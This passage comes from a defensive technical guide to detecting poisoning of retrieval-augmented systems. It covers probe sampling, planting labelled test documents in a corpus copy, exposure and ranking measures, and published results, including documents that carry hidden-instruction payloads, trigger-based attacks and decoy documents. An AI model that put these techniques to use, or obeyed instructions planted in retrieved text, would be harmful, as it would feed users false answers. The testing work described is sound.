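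Random sampling is a poor way to find narrow poison. Suppose a system receives 10,000 queries a day and the poison affects one question that comes up once a month. That question makes up one query in 300,000, so the operator would need about 900,000 random probes for a 95 percent chance of including it. Someone who thinks of the question can include it with a single probe. Sampling by topic falls between the two. If a topic accounts for 0.1 percent of traffic and the poison affects half of the queries about it, then p = 0.0005. The operator would need about 6,000 random probes from all traffic for a 95 percent chance of including an affected query, but five random probes from within the topic give a 97 percent chance.

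The calculation assumes that the probes are independent draws from the traffic. A hundred questions with ten paraphrases each make 1,000 probes, but if paraphrases usually succeed or fail together, their coverage is closer to that of 100 independent probes. Removing duplicates from a log also changes what p measures. A question that accounts for 5 percent of traffic appears only once in a list of distinct questions, so a sample from that list is much less likely to include it.

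Repeating the same probes adds little, because probes that miss a planted document this week will probably miss it next week too if the rest of the corpus stays much the same. Drawing 1,000 new probes each week raises the chance of finding a document with p = 0.001 from 63 percent after one week to 95 percent after three. A fixed set is still useful because its results are comparable over time and staff can review the clean passages behind it. Reviewing the passages for 3,000 probes would take up to 2,000 hours, compared with about 130 for 200 probes. A practical arrangement is to combine a reviewed set of perhaps 200 important questions with a changing random sample that relies on the unreviewed snapshot.

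### Triggers that no probe contains

If the operator's probe distribution never includes a trigger, then p = 0 for a document that responds only to that trigger. The formula then gives 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0 for any number of probes. The 95 percent figures apply only to poison that affects some of the queries in that distribution.

Such a document can still do harm, because p describes users' past queries and the trigger may appear in later ones, although someone has to put it there. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues) criticises experiments that require an optimised trigger in the user's query, since these don't show whether a natural query would retrieve the planted text. This objection is fair for a chatbot whose users type every word themselves, but weaker for a system that builds its queries from emails, web pages or forms, where an outsider may be able to supply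 some of the words.

Finding the trigger by guessing is impractical. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token sequences, and running them all at 1,000 queries a second would take more than 850 years. A query that is close to the trigger in meaning can also retrieve the planted cases. When Chen and colleagues reworded the trigger but kept its meaning, planted cases still filled every retrieved place in 66 to 88 percent of tests. But to write such a query, the operator would need to know roughly what the trigger meant.

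The trigger may be outside the user's question. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes attacks that place it in the instruction prompt, so the operator should run probes with the same instructions and templates as real queries. *RAGLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the language model has been tampered with to respond to an emoji. Adding the emoji left the top three documents unchanged for 80 to 86 percent of queries across three datasets. The clean and live results could match exactly even for a probe that contained the emoji, because the fault is in the model, not the documents.

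## Planting test documents in a copy of the corpus

A controlled test plants harmless, labelled documents in a copy of the corpus to check whether the comparison would catch an attack. It also shows which questions are easiest to hijack and how much the search settings matter.

### The procedure

1. Copy the clean corpus and its index to a place that no user or live service searches.
2. Run the test queries on the copy and save each ranked list with its scores, well past the cut-off (say, 50 documents when k is 5). Run them again and check that the lists match.
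3. Add the test documents for one query through the normal chunking and embedding steps, and record the identifier of every chunk this creates.
4. Run the queries and save the new lists.
5. Delete the test documents by identifier.
6. Run the queries once more. The lists should match those from step 2. If they don't, discard the result and restore the copy before testing the next query.

The test documents should be harmless to anyone who reads them. For the hotel question, a test page could set the nightly limit at 417 test credits, a figure that appears nowhere else and that nobody could act on. The label marking a document as a test belongs in its identifier, because adding a word such as "TEST" to the text would change the embedding.

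Step 6 matters because deletion may miss a chunk, or may hide a vector without restoring the index's earlier structure. *raginject*, an open-source testing tool, automates much of the procedure. It adds a document, asks a question, checks whether the document is among the sources and then deletes it. Its developers recommend using a test store, since a crash partway through can leave attack documents behind.

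A faulty test can make a system look safe. In LlamaIndex, for example, a query engine that the operator built before adding the test document will never retrieve it, because the engine uses a list of the documents that existed when it was built. To check for such faults, the tester can plant a document that repeats the question word for word. A dense retriever should rank this document at or near the top, so if it doesn't appear in the results, the test is probably faulty.

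The tester should also record retrieval separately from the model's response. When the retriever doesn't return a test document, *raginject* leaves the case out of its score because the model was never exposed to the attack. The *AI Testing Guide*, a public catalogue from the software-security foundation OWASP, lists embedding manipulation and indirect prompt injection as separate tests.

For a dense retriever that searches exhaustively, the operator can predict the result from the clean lists in step 2. A single test document enters the top-k if its score beats the entry threshold. With several test documents, the m-th best enters if it beats the clean document at rank k − m + 1. The operator can screen thousands of candidates this way without rebuilding anything, but still needs the full procedure to test chunking, reranking and approximate search.

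### What to measure

Let P(q) be the documents planted for query q, G(q) the genuine documents that help answer it, and R(q, L) the top k documents retrieved after planting. Exposure@k is the share of queries for which R(q, L) contains at least one document from P(q). Some papers call this the hit rate, or HR@k. Evidence retained is the share of queries for which R(q, L) contains at least one document from G(q).

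A third measure, nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), shows how near the top the genuine evidence is. In its simplest form, a relevant document at rank i earns

1 / log₂(i + 1)

A relevant document earns 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.36 in sixth. nDCG@k is the total for the top k results divided by the total for a perfect ordering. The loss is the percentage drop in nDCG@k from its clean value.

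In the hotel example, the only genuine page that states the limit was third in the clean results, so nDCG@3 was 0.5. The planted page pushed it to fourth, so nDCG@3 fell to zero. With k set to 4, the genuine page would have stayed in the results, and nDCG@4 would have fallen only from 0.5 to 0.43.

A query can retrieve evidence without poison, poison without evidence, both, or neither. Poison without evidence is the most dangerous case because nothing in the prompt contradicts the attacker.

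All of these measures except exposure require someone to decide which documents count as evidence. Researchers have already done this for public test collections, although they never judge every document. For a company's own corpus, staff have to mark these documents themselves, which they can do while reviewing the top results for the clean copy.

### Five test documents per question

In November 2026, Sung and colleagues published a controlled test with 623 queries, 300 from SciFact (5,183 scientific documents) and 323 from NFCorpus (3,633 medical documents). For each query, they planted up to five documents that contained the query's text followed by a sample of hidden instructions from a public benchmark.

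They tested BM25 and three other retrievers. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is an older way of making embeddings from which words occur together. The hybrid retriever merges the BM25 and LSA rankings, and BGE-small is a compact modern dense retriever. The table gives results for queries run with their own five planted documents in the corpus and none of those planted for other queries.

| Collection | Retriever | nDCG@10, clean | nDCG@10, planted | Exposure@10 | Queries with evidence, clean → planted |
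|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 100% | 80% → 74% |
| SciFact | LSA | 0.295 | 0.119 | 100% | 45% → 37% |
| SciFact | Hybrid | 0.465 | 0.183 | 100% | 66% → 55% |
| SciFact | BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.271 | 100% | not reported |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 88% | 68% → 62% |
| NFCorpus | LSA | 0.221 | 0.131 | 82% | 56% → 50% |
| NFCorpus | Hybrid | 0.267 | 0.160 | 91% | 62% → 55% |
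| NFCorpus | BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.205 | 99% | not reported |

For the first three retrievers, nDCG@10 fell by 40.2 to 61.5 percent. BGE-small had the best clean results on both collections, but its losses were similar, about 62 percent on SciFact and 41 percent on NFCorpus.

Less evidence disappeared than these losses suggest. With BM25 on SciFact, nDCG fell by 61.5 percent, but the share of queries with evidence in the top ten fell only from 80 to 74 percent. Most of the evidence moved down the list but stayed in the top ten. If five planted documents take the first five places, a relevant document that was first drops to sixth and scores 0.36 instead of 1, a 64 percent loss. A system that passes ten documents to the model would still include it, but one that passes five would not.

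A single planted document was nearly as likely to appear in the results as a group of five. With hybrid search, one document reached the top ten for every SciFact query and 89 percent of NFCorpus queries. Adding four more mainly pushed genuine evidence further down in the ranking.

The four states for hybrid search with five planted documents were:

| State | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without poison | 0% | 0.6% |
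| Evidence with poison | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| Poison without evidence | 45.3% | 36.5% |
| Neither | 0% | 8.4% |

Hybrid search failed to find evidence for 45.3 percent of the SciFact queries after the documents were planted, but it had already failed for 33.7 percent before. The planted documents therefore removed the evidence for only about another 12 percent. Without the clean baseline from step 2 of the procedure, a tester would attribute the full 45.3 percent to the attack.

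### Which part of the document gets it retrieved

A test document has two parts, the query text, which matches the question, and the payload, which the attacker wants the model to read. To separate their effects, the tester can plant one version with only the query text, one with the query text and the payload, and one with the query text and neutral filler of the same length as the payload. The lengths should match because BM25 penalises long documents, and extra text dilutes the query text's effect on an embedding.

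Sung and colleagues used two kinds of filler, a fixed harmless text and snippets of unrelated documents from the same collection. With BM25, the query text accounted for almost all of the damage. Adding the payload did not change nDCG on SciFact and changed it by only 0.004 on NFCorpus.

The added text mattered more for LSA and hybrid search on NFCorpus, where the payload made the planted documents slightly less harmful. Compared with the query text alone, adding the payload raised nDCG by 0.045 for LSA and 0.038 for hybrid search. The unrelated snippets weakened the planted documents even more than the payload did. So added text changes the ranking whether or not it is malicious, and the size of the change depends on the text. BGE-small behaved similarly, with the payload making almost no difference on SciFact and lowering exposure from 100 to 98.8 percent on NFCorpus.

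A tester who wants to avoid storing real attack text can therefore use harmless filler, but the result may understate exposure. With LSA on NFCorpus, exposure was 13.3 percentage points lower with the unrelated snippets than with the payload. With hybrid search, the gap was 3.4 points.

A payload usually isn't retrieved unless it includes text that matches the question. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang and colleagues ran 100 queries on each of 11 public collections. A planted instruction to answer "Yes" to everything never reached the top five results. Once they added a short text fitted to the question, a single planted document reached the top five almost every time on most of the collections. The search step therefore blocks off-topic text, but it is much less effective against false statements about the right subject, such as the plain false passages that Zou and colleagues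 tested.

### When the attacker knows only part of the question

An attacker rarely knows a user's exact words, so a test with the full question is close to the worst case. Sung and colleagues also planted documents that contained only two or four words from each query. They chose these words at random after removing very short and very common ones.

With hybrid search, documents containing two of the query's words reached the top ten for 85 percent of NFCorpus queries. This is weak evidence that matching a small part of a query is enough, because queries in that collection average only 2.5 usable words, and for 58 percent of them two words were the whole query.

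The long SciFact queries are a better test. For the 162 queries with at least eight usable words, two random words made up about 20 percent of the question on average, and exposure was 39.5 percent. With four words, or about 40 percent of the question, exposure rose to 89.5 percent. An attacker who can guess the main terms of a question therefore has a good chance against this retriever. Testers should report the share of the question the attacker knew so that the result can be applied elsewhere, since two words are most of a three-word search but a small part of a paragraph-long request.

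### The cost of filtering out close matches

Since the planted documents repeat the query, one remedy is to reject any document that contains too many of the query's words. Sung and colleagues tested this on hybrid search, giving rare words more weight. Rejecting documents that contained at least 95 percent of the query's words, by weight, removed every planted document built from a full query.

The filter lowered clean nDCG slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus's short queries are probably the reason, since a genuine page about a two-word subject will usually contain both words. For up to 4 percent of NFCorpus queries, the filter left fewer than ten documents to return.

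The strict filter was much less effective against documents that contained four words of the query, which still reached the top ten for 78 percent of SciFact queries and 22 percent of NFCorpus queries. Lowering the limit to 40 percent cut these figures to 5.3 and 0.3 percent, but clean nDCG fell sharply to 0.082 and 0.065, so the filter damaged search more than the attack did. No single limit worked well on both collections, so an operator considering such a filter should measure its effect on both clean results and planted documents.

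The team also tried reordering the results to favour variety, but exposure did not change on either collection. Reordering might separate the five similar planted documents, but any one of them was enough to count as exposure.

### One target or all of them

In the results above, Sung and colleagues tested each query against the clean collection plus its own five planted documents, which made up about 0.1 percent of the total. They also planted the documents for every query at once. This added 1,500 documents to SciFact, or 22 percent of the enlarged collection, and 1,615 to NFCorpus, or 31 percent.

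Planting the documents for all questions at once changes what the test measures, because documents written for one question turn up in the results for another. With LSA on NFCorpus, the average number of planted documents in the top ten rose from 3.6 to 7.2, and the share of queries with genuine evidence fell from 50 to 33 percent. Exposure to the documents planted for a given query fell slightly, from 82.4 to 80.5 percent, because they competed with the other planted documents. Exposure to any planted document was 96.6 percent.

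An operator worried about an attacker targeting one question should plant test documents for one target at a time. Planting for all targets at once would exaggerate the loss of evidence and could hide some of the exposure. Planting this way is a fair test only of a collection that attackers have flooded.

Planting documents for one target at a time takes hundreds of separate runs. If the retriever scores each document independently, the tester can instead plant the documents for all targets at once, then remove the other targets' documents from each ranked list. If the saved lists are long enough, the result is the same list that a separate run would have produced. This does not hold for approximate search, and it holds for BM25 only if the tester freezes the word statistics.

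### Corpus size and competition

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measured how exposure changes as a collection grows. Qian built one fluent planted document for each of 3,452 questions and searched for these documents among progressively larger samples of Wikipedia.

| Passages | Exposure@10 |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% |
| 1 million | 81.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% |
| 10 million | 77.8% |
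| 21 million | 74.2% |

Exposure fell by 12 points while the collection grew 210-fold. The figures for collections of 5 million passages or more come from a sample of 1,500 questions and have a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points, so the decline is real, though small for such a large increase in size.

Chang and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between a collection's size and its vulnerability across 11 collections, the largest of which had 8.8 million passages. Vulnerability depended instead on the average score of the fifth-ranked clean document, which a planted document must beat to enter the top five. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, that average was 0.82 for queries where their attack failed and 0.75 for queries where it succeeded. On NFCorpus, the average was about 0.64 and the attack never failed.

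The two results are compatible. Chang and colleagues compared collections on different subjects, and a huge collection with little material relevant to a question can have a lower threshold than a small specialist one. Qian enlarged a single collection, where each addition either raises the threshold or leaves it unchanged. Most of the added passages were unrelated to the test questions, which would explain why 21 million of them made so little difference.

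Adding relevant texts seems to have a much larger effect. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) expanded five question-answering collections with extra texts that contained the correct answers. They scored how fully the search returned the planted texts, with 1 as the maximum. For the PoisonedRAG attack without access to the retriever, the score on Natural Questions fell from 0.96 to 0.48 after a medium expansion and to 0.19 after a large one. Before the expansion, most questions had only one correct text in the top five, which left four places for planted texts. Operators can therefore find weak spots before any test by looking for the questions with the lowest entry thresholds, which are the ones the corpus covers worst and the easiest to hijack.

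It also explains why a small test copy overstates exposure. Suppose the operator saves time by testing on a random 1 percent of the corpus, with k set to 5. The fifth-ranked document in that copy would rank around 500th in the full corpus, so a planted document only has to outrank a much less relevant document to be retrieved. The developers of *raginject* warn that in a collection of a few dozen documents, almost anything can reach the top three or five. The two collections that Sung and colleagues used are also small by commercial standards, so their exposure figures may be too high for a company with millions of documents.

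A tester can still get accurate results from a reduced copy of the corpus by choosing its contents by query. If the retriever scores documents independently, a copy that contains the full corpus's top-k for every test query has the same entry thresholds as the full corpus. If the system reranks 50 candidates, the copy needs all 50 for each query. With 200 test queries, that is at most 10,000 passages, however large the original is.

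### Retriever, depth and hybrid search

Pereira and colleagues estimated the separate effect of each setting across their 432 configurations. Compared with BM25, a dense retriever lowered exposure by 4 percentage points, and a graph-based retriever, which follows links between documents, lowered it by 17. Raising k from 2 to 5 increased exposure by 9 points. Chunk length and overlap made little difference within the narrow range they tried.

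BM25 did poorly partly because the planted passages repeated key terms from the questions. On NFCorpus, Sung and colleagues found the opposite order, with 99 percent exposure for BGE-small and 88 percent for BM25. A retriever that did well in a published test may do badly on another corpus or against another kind of document, so the operator has to test the one in use.

The test documents also have to suit that retriever. Qian's documents, fitted to Contriever, had an exposure of 84.6 percent on it and 57 to 73 percent on five other systems. An operator who uses test documents built for a different retriever will probably underestimate what a better-informed attacker could do.

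Test results can depend heavily on the choice of test document. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents in a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security, and counted an attack as successful when both documents reached the top five. Vector search alone returned both in 19 of 50 attacks, while hybrid search, which adds BM25, returned both in none. Thornton had fitted the documents to the embeddings, so they were close to the query in meaning but had few of the words that BM25 matches.

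When Thornton fitted documents to both kinds of search, the hybrid system returned the pair in all 25 trials. The paper's main success rate for this attack is lower, at 20 to 44 percent, because it counts only pairs that also stayed out of the results for harmless queries. The 25 trials used a sample of 2,000 documents, which would have made retrieval easier. On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, hybrid search returned even the documents fitted to embeddings alone in all 25 trials. The drop from 38 percent to zero therefore applies only to one attack on one collection.

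Other results suggest a smaller benefit. Hybrid search reduced exposure to Qian's documents from 84.6 to 79.2 percent. A reranker alone reduced it to 73.2 percent, and the two together reduced it to 67.3 percent. In Sung and colleagues' test, where the planted documents contained the words of the question, exposure on NFCorpus was higher with hybrid search than with BM25 or LSA alone.

Pereira and colleagues gave some of their systems a second database with the same contents. When the second database was clean, the poisoned passage ranked about 1.7 places lower on average. Poisoning both databases cancelled almost all of this drop. A second source therefore helps if the attacker cannot write to it, but a mirror that copies every change from the first would also copy the poison.

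### How certain the result is

A test on 300 queries estimates what would happen on others like them, so the result needs a margin of error. The usual way to calculate one when comparing two conditions is the paired bootstrap. The tester first subtracts one condition's result from the other's for each query. The tester then draws 300 queries at random with replacement, averages their differences, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of those averages gives the confidence interval.

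Pairing matters because some questions are much harder than others, and this variation can hide a small effect. When Sung and colleagues compared planted documents with and without the payload, the difference in nDCG for LSA on NFCorpus had an interval of 0.033 to 0.059, so the payload had a measurable effect. For hybrid search on SciFact, the interval was −0.0002 to 0.0010, which includes zero. They resampled whole queries instead of treating each document as a separate trial, because five documents planted for one question tend to succeed or fail together.

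The bootstrap stops working when every query gives the same result. If none of 50 queries retrieves a test document, every resample also gives zero, and the interval runs from zero to zero. The formula that set the number of probes gives a better answer. With p as the true exposure rate and n as the number of independent trials, setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5 percent gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

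Zero exposures in 50 trials is therefore consistent with a true rate as high as about 6 percent, and zero in 300 with a rate as high as 1 percent. Given Thornton's zero in 50, hybrid search could still return the pair in as many as about one attack in 17. Thornton ran the same 50 attacks with three different mixes of BM25 and vector search, so n is still 50. In a smaller test on 156,777 documents from a security company, none of three attacks built for other collections succeeded. With n = 3, the approximation is too rough to use, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63 percent.

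The trials also have to be independent. Thornton's 25 successes against hybrid search came from five scenarios, each repeated with five random starting points. Treating these as 25 independent trials gives a lower limit of 88 percent on the true success rate. If the repeats of a scenario always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only five trials, and the lower limit is about 55 percent.

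The limit applies only to the type of document the tester planted, however large n is. Chang and colleagues planted an instruction that failed on all 1,100 queries, which puts its exposure rate below about 0.3 percent for similar queries, but the version with text fitted to the question succeeded almost every time. A result of zero can also depend on details of the set-up. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the trigger attack of Chaudhari and colleagues for their benchmark and got a retrieval score of 0.00 on Natural Questions, even though they used Contriever, the same retriever on which the original attack had rarely failed.

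## Measuring the difference between clean and live results

If an operator has only added documents since making the clean copy, every new entrant should be one of the added documents and score above the entry threshold. If an old document enters the results, someone has deleted or edited a document, or the measurement is wrong.

### Why a new entrant must be a new document

This property depends on four conditions:

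- The search is exact, meaning it scores every document.
- Old documents have the same embeddings on both sides.
- Each document's score depends only on that document and the query.
- Nobody has deleted or edited an old document.

If an old document is not in the clean top-k, at least k old documents score higher. Those documents are all still in the live corpus with the same scores, so it cannot be in the live top-k either. Every new entrant must therefore be an addition. An addition that scores below the entry threshold can't enter, because all k documents in the clean top-k outrank it.

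Documents tied at the threshold can fall on either side of it, and ties are common in some systems. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found that 26 percent of the documents listed in six years of entries to a web-search evaluation shared a score with another. A dense retriever also gives identical copies of a text the same score. Breaking ties by one fixed rule, such as alphabetical order of document identifiers, in both clean and live retrieval prevents old documents from swapping places at random.

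Deleting a document from the top k moves the document in place k + 1 into the results, even though that document hasn't changed. The operator can correct for this by removing deleted documents from the saved clean list and using the top k of the rest as the baseline. The proof then holds again, because every document in the baseline is also in the live corpus.

### A worked example

Suppose k is 5, the clean results are D1 to D5, and somebody adds three documents, A, B and C, to the corpus.

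| Rank | Clean corpus | Score | Live corpus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | 0.82 | A (new) | 0.85 |
| 2 | D2 | 0.79 | D1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | D3 | 0.77 | D2 | 0.79 |
| 4 | D4 | 0.74 | D3 | 0.77 |
| 5 | D5 | 0.71 | D4 | 0.74 |
| Not retrieved | | | B (new) | 0.73 |
| Not retrieved | | | D5 | 0.71 |
| Not retrieved | | | C (new) | 0.60 |

A enters at the top and D5 drops out. Together, the two top-five lists contain six different documents and share four, so their overlap is 4/6. C scores below the clean entry threshold of 0.71 and would not have entered even as the only addition. B scores above 0.71 and would have entered on its own, but A raised the threshold to 0.74.

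Comparing the two lists would not reveal B. If a reviewer finds A hostile and deletes it, B moves into fifth place. An attacker could plant A as a decoy for this purpose. An honest announcement can also hide a hostile page that may appear when a user words the question differently.

The operator should therefore test each new document alone, which doesn't require a second full search. During the clean run, the operator saves each probe's embedding and entry threshold. When new documents arrive, the operator embeds them, scores each one against every saved probe embedding, and flags any score above that probe's threshold. With 2,000 new documents and 3,200 probes, this takes 6.4 million vector comparisons. Searching a corpus of 2.7 million documents again would take 8.6 billion.

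Testing documents one at a time does not show their combined effect. Five new documents that all score above 0.82 would each displace only D5 when tested individually, but together they would replace the whole list. The operator still needs the full live run to see which documents currently reach the model.

### Measures of change

| Measure | Definition | In the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
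| New-entrant count | Documents in the live top-k but not the clean top-k | 1 | Where the new document ranks and what it contains |
| Score margin | A new document's score minus the entry threshold | A: 0.14; B: 0.02; C: −0.11 | What the document replaced |
| Displacement | Clean documents that drop out, and how far the others fall | D5 drops out; D1 to D4 fall one place | Whether the lost documents held useful evidence |
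| Jaccard overlap | Documents in both lists, divided by documents in either | 4/6 | Order |
| Rank-biased overlap | Average agreement at every depth, weighted towards the top | 0.68 | Which documents changed |

Score margins are hard to compare across queries. A's margin of 0.14 is large here because only 0.11 separates D1 from D5, but it could be trivial under BM25, whose scores have no fixed upper limit. Dividing the margin by the spread of the clean scores makes margins easier to compare. A large margin does not prove an attack, since a legitimate page written to answer this question would also have one.

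When both lists have k documents, the number that drop out always equals the number of new entrants, so displacement is useful only for identifying which documents were lost. In the hotel example, the one page that dropped out was the only one that gave the real limit.

Jaccard overlap also follows directly from the count. With x new entrants, it is

(k − x) / (k + x)

Jaccard overlap is mainly useful for comparing tests that use different values of k. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2024), which used it to compare embedding models, points out that it ignores order. Some reports instead give the share of the old list that survives, (k − x)/k. In the worked example, that share is 80 percent, while the Jaccard overlap is 67 percent, so reports should state which measure they use. With k set to 5, a single new entrant takes a query below the 85 to 95 percent that tianpan.co calls healthy, so that range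 can only be an average over many queries.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that share only some of their items and in which the top places matter most. Let A_d be the share of documents that the two lists have in common in their first d places. Then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

The persistence p is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the top places. In the worked example, the agreements are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. The sum continues beyond the fifth place, and the rest is usually estimated by assuming that agreement stays at its last observed value.

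| Where A enters | Jaccard overlap | RBO, p = 0.9 | RBO, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Fifth place | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

An RBO score is hard to interpret without its value of p. RBO's emphasis on the top places can also mislead, because the model receives all k documents. If the planted hotel page had entered in third place, it would still have pushed out the travel policy, but RBO would have been much closer to 1.

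Kendall's tau is useful for checking the comparison itself. Among all pairs of documents that appear in both lists, it is the share in the same order minus the share in opposite order. Under the four conditions, old documents keep their scores and therefore their order, so tau is 1 however many documents an attacker plants. A lower value means that the scores of old documents have changed.

### How much change honest growth causes

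Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, measured these quantities before and after adding benign documents. They indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 more documents, and ran the same queries again. On average, about 80 percent of the original top 50 documents stayed in the top 50, and for one type of index this share ranged from 64 to 92 percent across queries. RBO averaged about 0.73, and Kendall's tau was 1 for all three types of index, so the new documents displaced some of the old ones without reordering the rest.

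The 80 percent figure is expected by chance. If the new documents resemble the old ones, their expected share of the results equals their share of the corpus, which here was 1,980 out of 9,900, or 20 percent.

The same rule fits the much larger expansion that Ning and Li tested, from one part of a web collection to all seven. If the parts were equal in size, the rule predicts that an average of 1.14 of the original eight results would remain and that 29 percent of questions would keep none of them. On two sets of questions, the measured averages were 1.19 and 1.09, and 28 and 30 percent of questions kept none.

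An operator can use this rule to estimate how many harmless new entrants to expect. If new documents make up 1 percent of the live corpus, 200 probes with k set to 5 should produce about 10 new entrants. A much higher count means the additions match the probes unusually well. The cause could be poisoning, or staff may have been writing about topics people ask about.

### When old documents appear without deletions or edits

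#### Approximate search

HNSW, a common method of approximate search, links each document's vector to some of its neighbours and searches by following the links. The links depend on the order in which documents entered the index, and new documents can change them, so the search may miss an old document on the clean side but find it on the live side.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested how rebuilding an HNSW index affects search results, using 4,977 passages and 33 queries. At the software's default search depth, which considers 10 candidates at a time, rebuilding from the same passages in reverse order kept the top six results the same for only 5 queries, while rebuilding in the original order on a single processor thread kept them the same for all 33. At a depth of 100 or more, every rebuild gave the same results.

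Reversing the order had less effect on the vector search in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, where the results stayed the same for 26 queries. But even an identical rebuild changed the results for 3 queries. The pipeline tested in the paper, which Suzuki's employer sells, gave the same results every time. It should do so by design, however, because it uses exact search, which doesn't depend on how the index was built.

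Wang and Tallent rebuilt several types of approximate index five times and got identical results, but they kept the random seed fixed. Results that repeat under fixed settings can still change when the insertion order changes or new documents are added.

Old documents can also become unreachable in an HNSW index. In *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) repeatedly deleted and reinserted a random 5 percent of a collection. After about 3,000 rounds, 3 to 4 percent of the items had no links leading to them, so even deeper searches could not find them. If this happens to a document in the clean top-k, another old document takes its place. Rebuilding the index, as recommended earlier for the comparison, restores the missing documents in the test copy but not in the index that serves users.

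#### Word statistics

With BM25, adding documents changes the weights of words. If 100 of 10,000 documents contain "hotel" and 200 contain "cap", a common version of the formula gives "hotel" a weight of 4.6 and "cap" a weight of 3.9. For the query "hotel cap", a page containing only "hotel" then outranks an otherwise similar page containing only "cap".

If staff then add 300 long documents that mention hotels in passing, the weight of "hotel" falls to 3.2 and the "cap" page moves ahead. That page could enter the top-k even though nobody changed it and none of the 300 new documents ranks highly.

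Freezing the word statistics, as Sung and colleagues did for their single-target tests, restores the property. But users get results based on the live statistics, so the operator should run both versions. If document scores are fixed, adding documents written for other queries should also never raise the rank of a query's own planted documents. But in Sung and colleagues' BM25 results on NFCorpus, exposure to a query's own planted documents rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent when the documents for all queries were present. Either the scores differed between the two runs or the search handled ties differently.

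Deleted documents can still affect the statistics. When Suzuki added a document to Elasticsearch and then deleted it, the BM25 scores changed for all 33 queries because Elasticsearch had kept the document in its files. The top six results changed for only one query. Splitting the index into three parts changed the results for 30 queries.

#### Rank fusion

Hybrid systems often combine two rankings by position. In the method Sung and colleagues used, a document at position r in a ranking scores 1/(60 + r), and its final score is the sum of its scores from both rankings. Adding a document can therefore lower the scores of existing documents by pushing them down the rankings.

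In the invented example below, k is 1 and N is the new document.

| Document | BM25 rank | Vector rank, before → after | Combined score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4 → 5 | 0.03202 → 0.03178 |
| Y | 3 | 2 → 2 | 0.03200 → 0.03200 |
| N | Not ranked | Absent → 3 | Absent → 0.01587 |

N pushes X down one place in the vector ranking, which is enough to put Y first. Y, an old document, enters the results, while N, which caused the change, never appears in them. To find N, the operator has to compare the BM25 and vector rankings separately, before the system combines them.

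#### Rerankers

A reranker that scores each candidate separately can cause the same problem, because it receives only a limited number of candidates. Suppose the search sends it 50, and the reranker normally moves the 50th up to third. A new document that ranks 30th in the search pushes that candidate to 51st, so it never reaches the reranker. If the reranker then gives the new document a low score, another old document replaces the missing candidate in the final results. The operator can detect this by comparing the 50 candidates as well as the final results.

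Some rerankers compare candidates with one another. For example, a language model may order the whole list, or a diversity rule may skip documents that resemble ones already chosen. Adding one document can then move some old documents down the ranking and others up, so the property no longer holds for the final list.

#### New chunks and new embeddings

Unchanged text can look new when chunk boundaries move. Scanned pages can cause a similar problem before chunking, when their text is extracted. Suzuki found that the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 documents with scanned pages when the system processed 16 documents at once without settings to keep the output stable.

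Changing the embedding model has a much larger effect. Wang and Tallent ran three models on the same 5,000 documents with exact search, and any two models shared only 43 to 54 percent of their top 50 results. If a provider replaced its model without notice, about half of the results could therefore change even if the documents stayed the same.

Storing numbers at lower precision matters far less. Wang and Tallent found that the least precise format they tested moved vectors by about 0.006. If the vectors have length 1 and the query's vector stays the same, this changes a score by at most about 0.006, so it affects only documents very close to the threshold. Hardware can also change which passages are retrieved. When Suzuki ran the same pipeline on a different model of graphics card, the retrieved passages changed for 126 of 776 items, partly because the text extracted from some scanned pages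 changed.

### Comparing the clean corpus with itself

The operator can measure this background noise by running the whole comparison with the clean corpus on both sides. Any difference must come from the system, since the documents are the same. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) reports a fault found by this kind of check. Supposedly identical runs varied too much, and the researchers found that rebuilding their vector index changed the results for the same queries.

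The two runs should differ in the same ways that the real clean and live runs will. Repeating the queries on one saved index measures only the randomness of the search. Building a second index, with the documents in a different order and the usual number of threads, also measures the variation from building the index. The operator can also remove a random 1 percent of the clean documents, build an index from the rest, and add the 1 percent back. This shows how many new entrants harmless growth causes. Any old document that newly appears in the results after this step is an error.

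To separate noise from real change, the operator can subtract the average clean–live overlap from the average clean–clean overlap. If the average overlap is 0.97 between clean runs and 0.90 between clean and live runs, the documents reduced it by about 0.07. Ning and Li ran all 1,800 of their searches twice and got the same documents in the same order each time, so they had no search noise to subtract.

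An average can hide unstable queries. *Analyzing and Reducing Search Quality Differences in Vector Similarity Search* (2026) found that approximate search misses more of the true nearest documents for some groups of queries than for others, with every embedding model and index type tested. The operator should therefore measure noise for each query or topic. Five identical runs are not enough to show that a query is stable. Suzuki calculates that, at 95 percent confidence, the chance of a change could still be as high as 45 percent per run.

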